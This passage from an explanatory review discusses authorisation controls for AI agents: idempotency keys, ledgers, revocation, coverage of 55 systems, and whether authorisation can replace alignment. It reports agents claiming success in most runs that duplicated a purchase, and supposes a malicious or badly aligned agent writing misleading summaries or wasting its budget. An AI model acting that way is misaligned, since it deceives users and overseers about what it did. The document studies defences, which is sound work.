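The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that stays the same across attempts so the service can recognise a repeat. When every service accepted keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying.

Models can be sensitive to how a key is described. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the extra one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models got all 40 right. Having ordinary software attach the key seems safer, and when Li did this, 99% of runs completed every action exactly once.

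*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that a ledger limits which requests the system sends, but only the receiving service can prevent a repeated request from taking effect twice. If the shop ignores the key, the ledger may count one purchase while two pairs arrive. The agent's own account is a poor way to detect the duplicate, because the agent reported success in 90% of Li's runs that had one.

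Keys also work only if the second attempt repeats the first. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may respond to a timeout by choosing another shop or splitting the order, and neither shop could then recognise the duplicate. The ledger can still stop the second purchase if the first reservation is still in place and both shops' checks use the same ledger.

### Revocation

If the user changes her mind, she can revoke the grant. In AGAC, this raises the grant's version number, and the ledger rejects new reservations under the old version. If an order has already reached the shop, only the shop can cancel it. If the order's outcome is unknown, revocation blocks a retry but does not show whether she has bought the trainers.

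Agents working offline may not learn of the change for some time. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), another proposed design, recommends short-lived grants, online checks for risky actions, and a stated maximum delay for revocation.

No system can revoke a disclosure once Alice has read the summary. AGAC therefore requires fresh human approval for irreversible effects, including payments and disclosures. This requirement is reasonable for a rare transfer, but for an assistant that sends mail all day, it would bring back the frequent prompts that Claude Code's users approved almost automatically.

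### What existing systems cover

Wei and Xiong mapped 55 recent systems onto AGAC's five parts. For example, they placed CaMeL and Fides under grants and data flow, and MiniScope and Prudentia under planning. They found no working mechanism that covers all five parts. Many systems generate policies, but very few handle reservations, retries and revocation across services. No system carried one set of restrictions from the grant to the final effect.

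The result depends partly on the categories, which Wei and Xiong designed themselves, but they published the full mapping so that others can check it. Their table lists OpenAI's enterprise guidance and two Google DeepMind documents as covering all five parts, but these documents give advice and contain no formal test that software could apply.

The mapping shows gaps in other systems, but not that AGAC would fill them in practice. Wei and Xiong have specified the model, including message formats and six benchmark tasks, but have not measured it in deployment. Nobody yet knows how many legitimate calls it would refuse because of coarse contracts, or what the ledger and contract registry would cost to run. Wei and Xiong worry that the cost could lead companies to adopt the model in name only.

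Many services would have to improve a great deal before they could check whether a call's effects fit a task. Wei and Xiong cite a measurement of 7,973 live remote MCP servers in which about 41% offered tools with no authentication, which means they did not check even who was calling.

### Authorisation and alignment

Wei and Xiong's central claim is that authorisation is the means of controlling agents, rather than alignment (getting a model to pursue what people want). Uchibeke made almost the same claim for company rules, calling the gap between what agents can do and what they should do "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem".

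As in APort's contest, persuading the model does not help an attacker, because the Permit test does not take the model's reasoning as input. If the assumptions hold, even a malicious model could cause only the effects in the grant. Authorisation would still matter even if models were perfectly aligned with their users. *How Agents Ask for Permission* notes that permissions sometimes have to work against a user's aims, as when a support worker wants to give a refund that her employer forbids.

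But the test needs a grant, and users' requests often do not contain one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and leaves open whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket or who may see the user's identity documents. In AGAC, the grant service has to fill in these details from the task, company policy and the user's permissions. Wei and Xiong do not specify how the service interprets the user's request.

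Given the request "clean up old branches", the grant service could permit deleting branches on the programmer's machine or on the team's server. The Permit test would enforce either grant, and all five theorems would still hold. If a language model writes the grant, the alignment problem moves from the agent to that model, much as errors did with intent certificates.

The grant service could instead ask her. *Beyond OAuth* takes this approach in its tests, which include vague requests and more precise versions of the same tasks. The system should allow the actions in the precise versions but ask the user for permission in the vague ones. This puts the decision with the right person, though experience with Claude Code suggests she may approve without much thought.

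A grant can also be too narrow. *Conflux* (2026), which proposes a different authority rule, acknowledges that the rule does not show an operator whether a policy leaves the agent enough capability for its task. In AGAC, an empty grant would satisfy every theorem but leave the agent unable to do anything.

Alignment therefore matters more when the grant leaves more for the agent to decide. A badly aligned agent that is only permitted to send summary S to Alice can still write a misleading summary, but it cannot choose who receives it. If it is permitted to spend $3,000 on travel, it can waste the whole amount without breaking a rule. Wei and Xiong's conclusion is more accurate than their central claim. They concede there that authorisation does not make an agent's behaviour competent or benign, and that "alignment keeps that half of the contract".

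Surapani and colleagues found no standard for translating a task described in ordinary language into limits that software can check. Wei and Xiong list verifying such translations as one of their ten open research problems.
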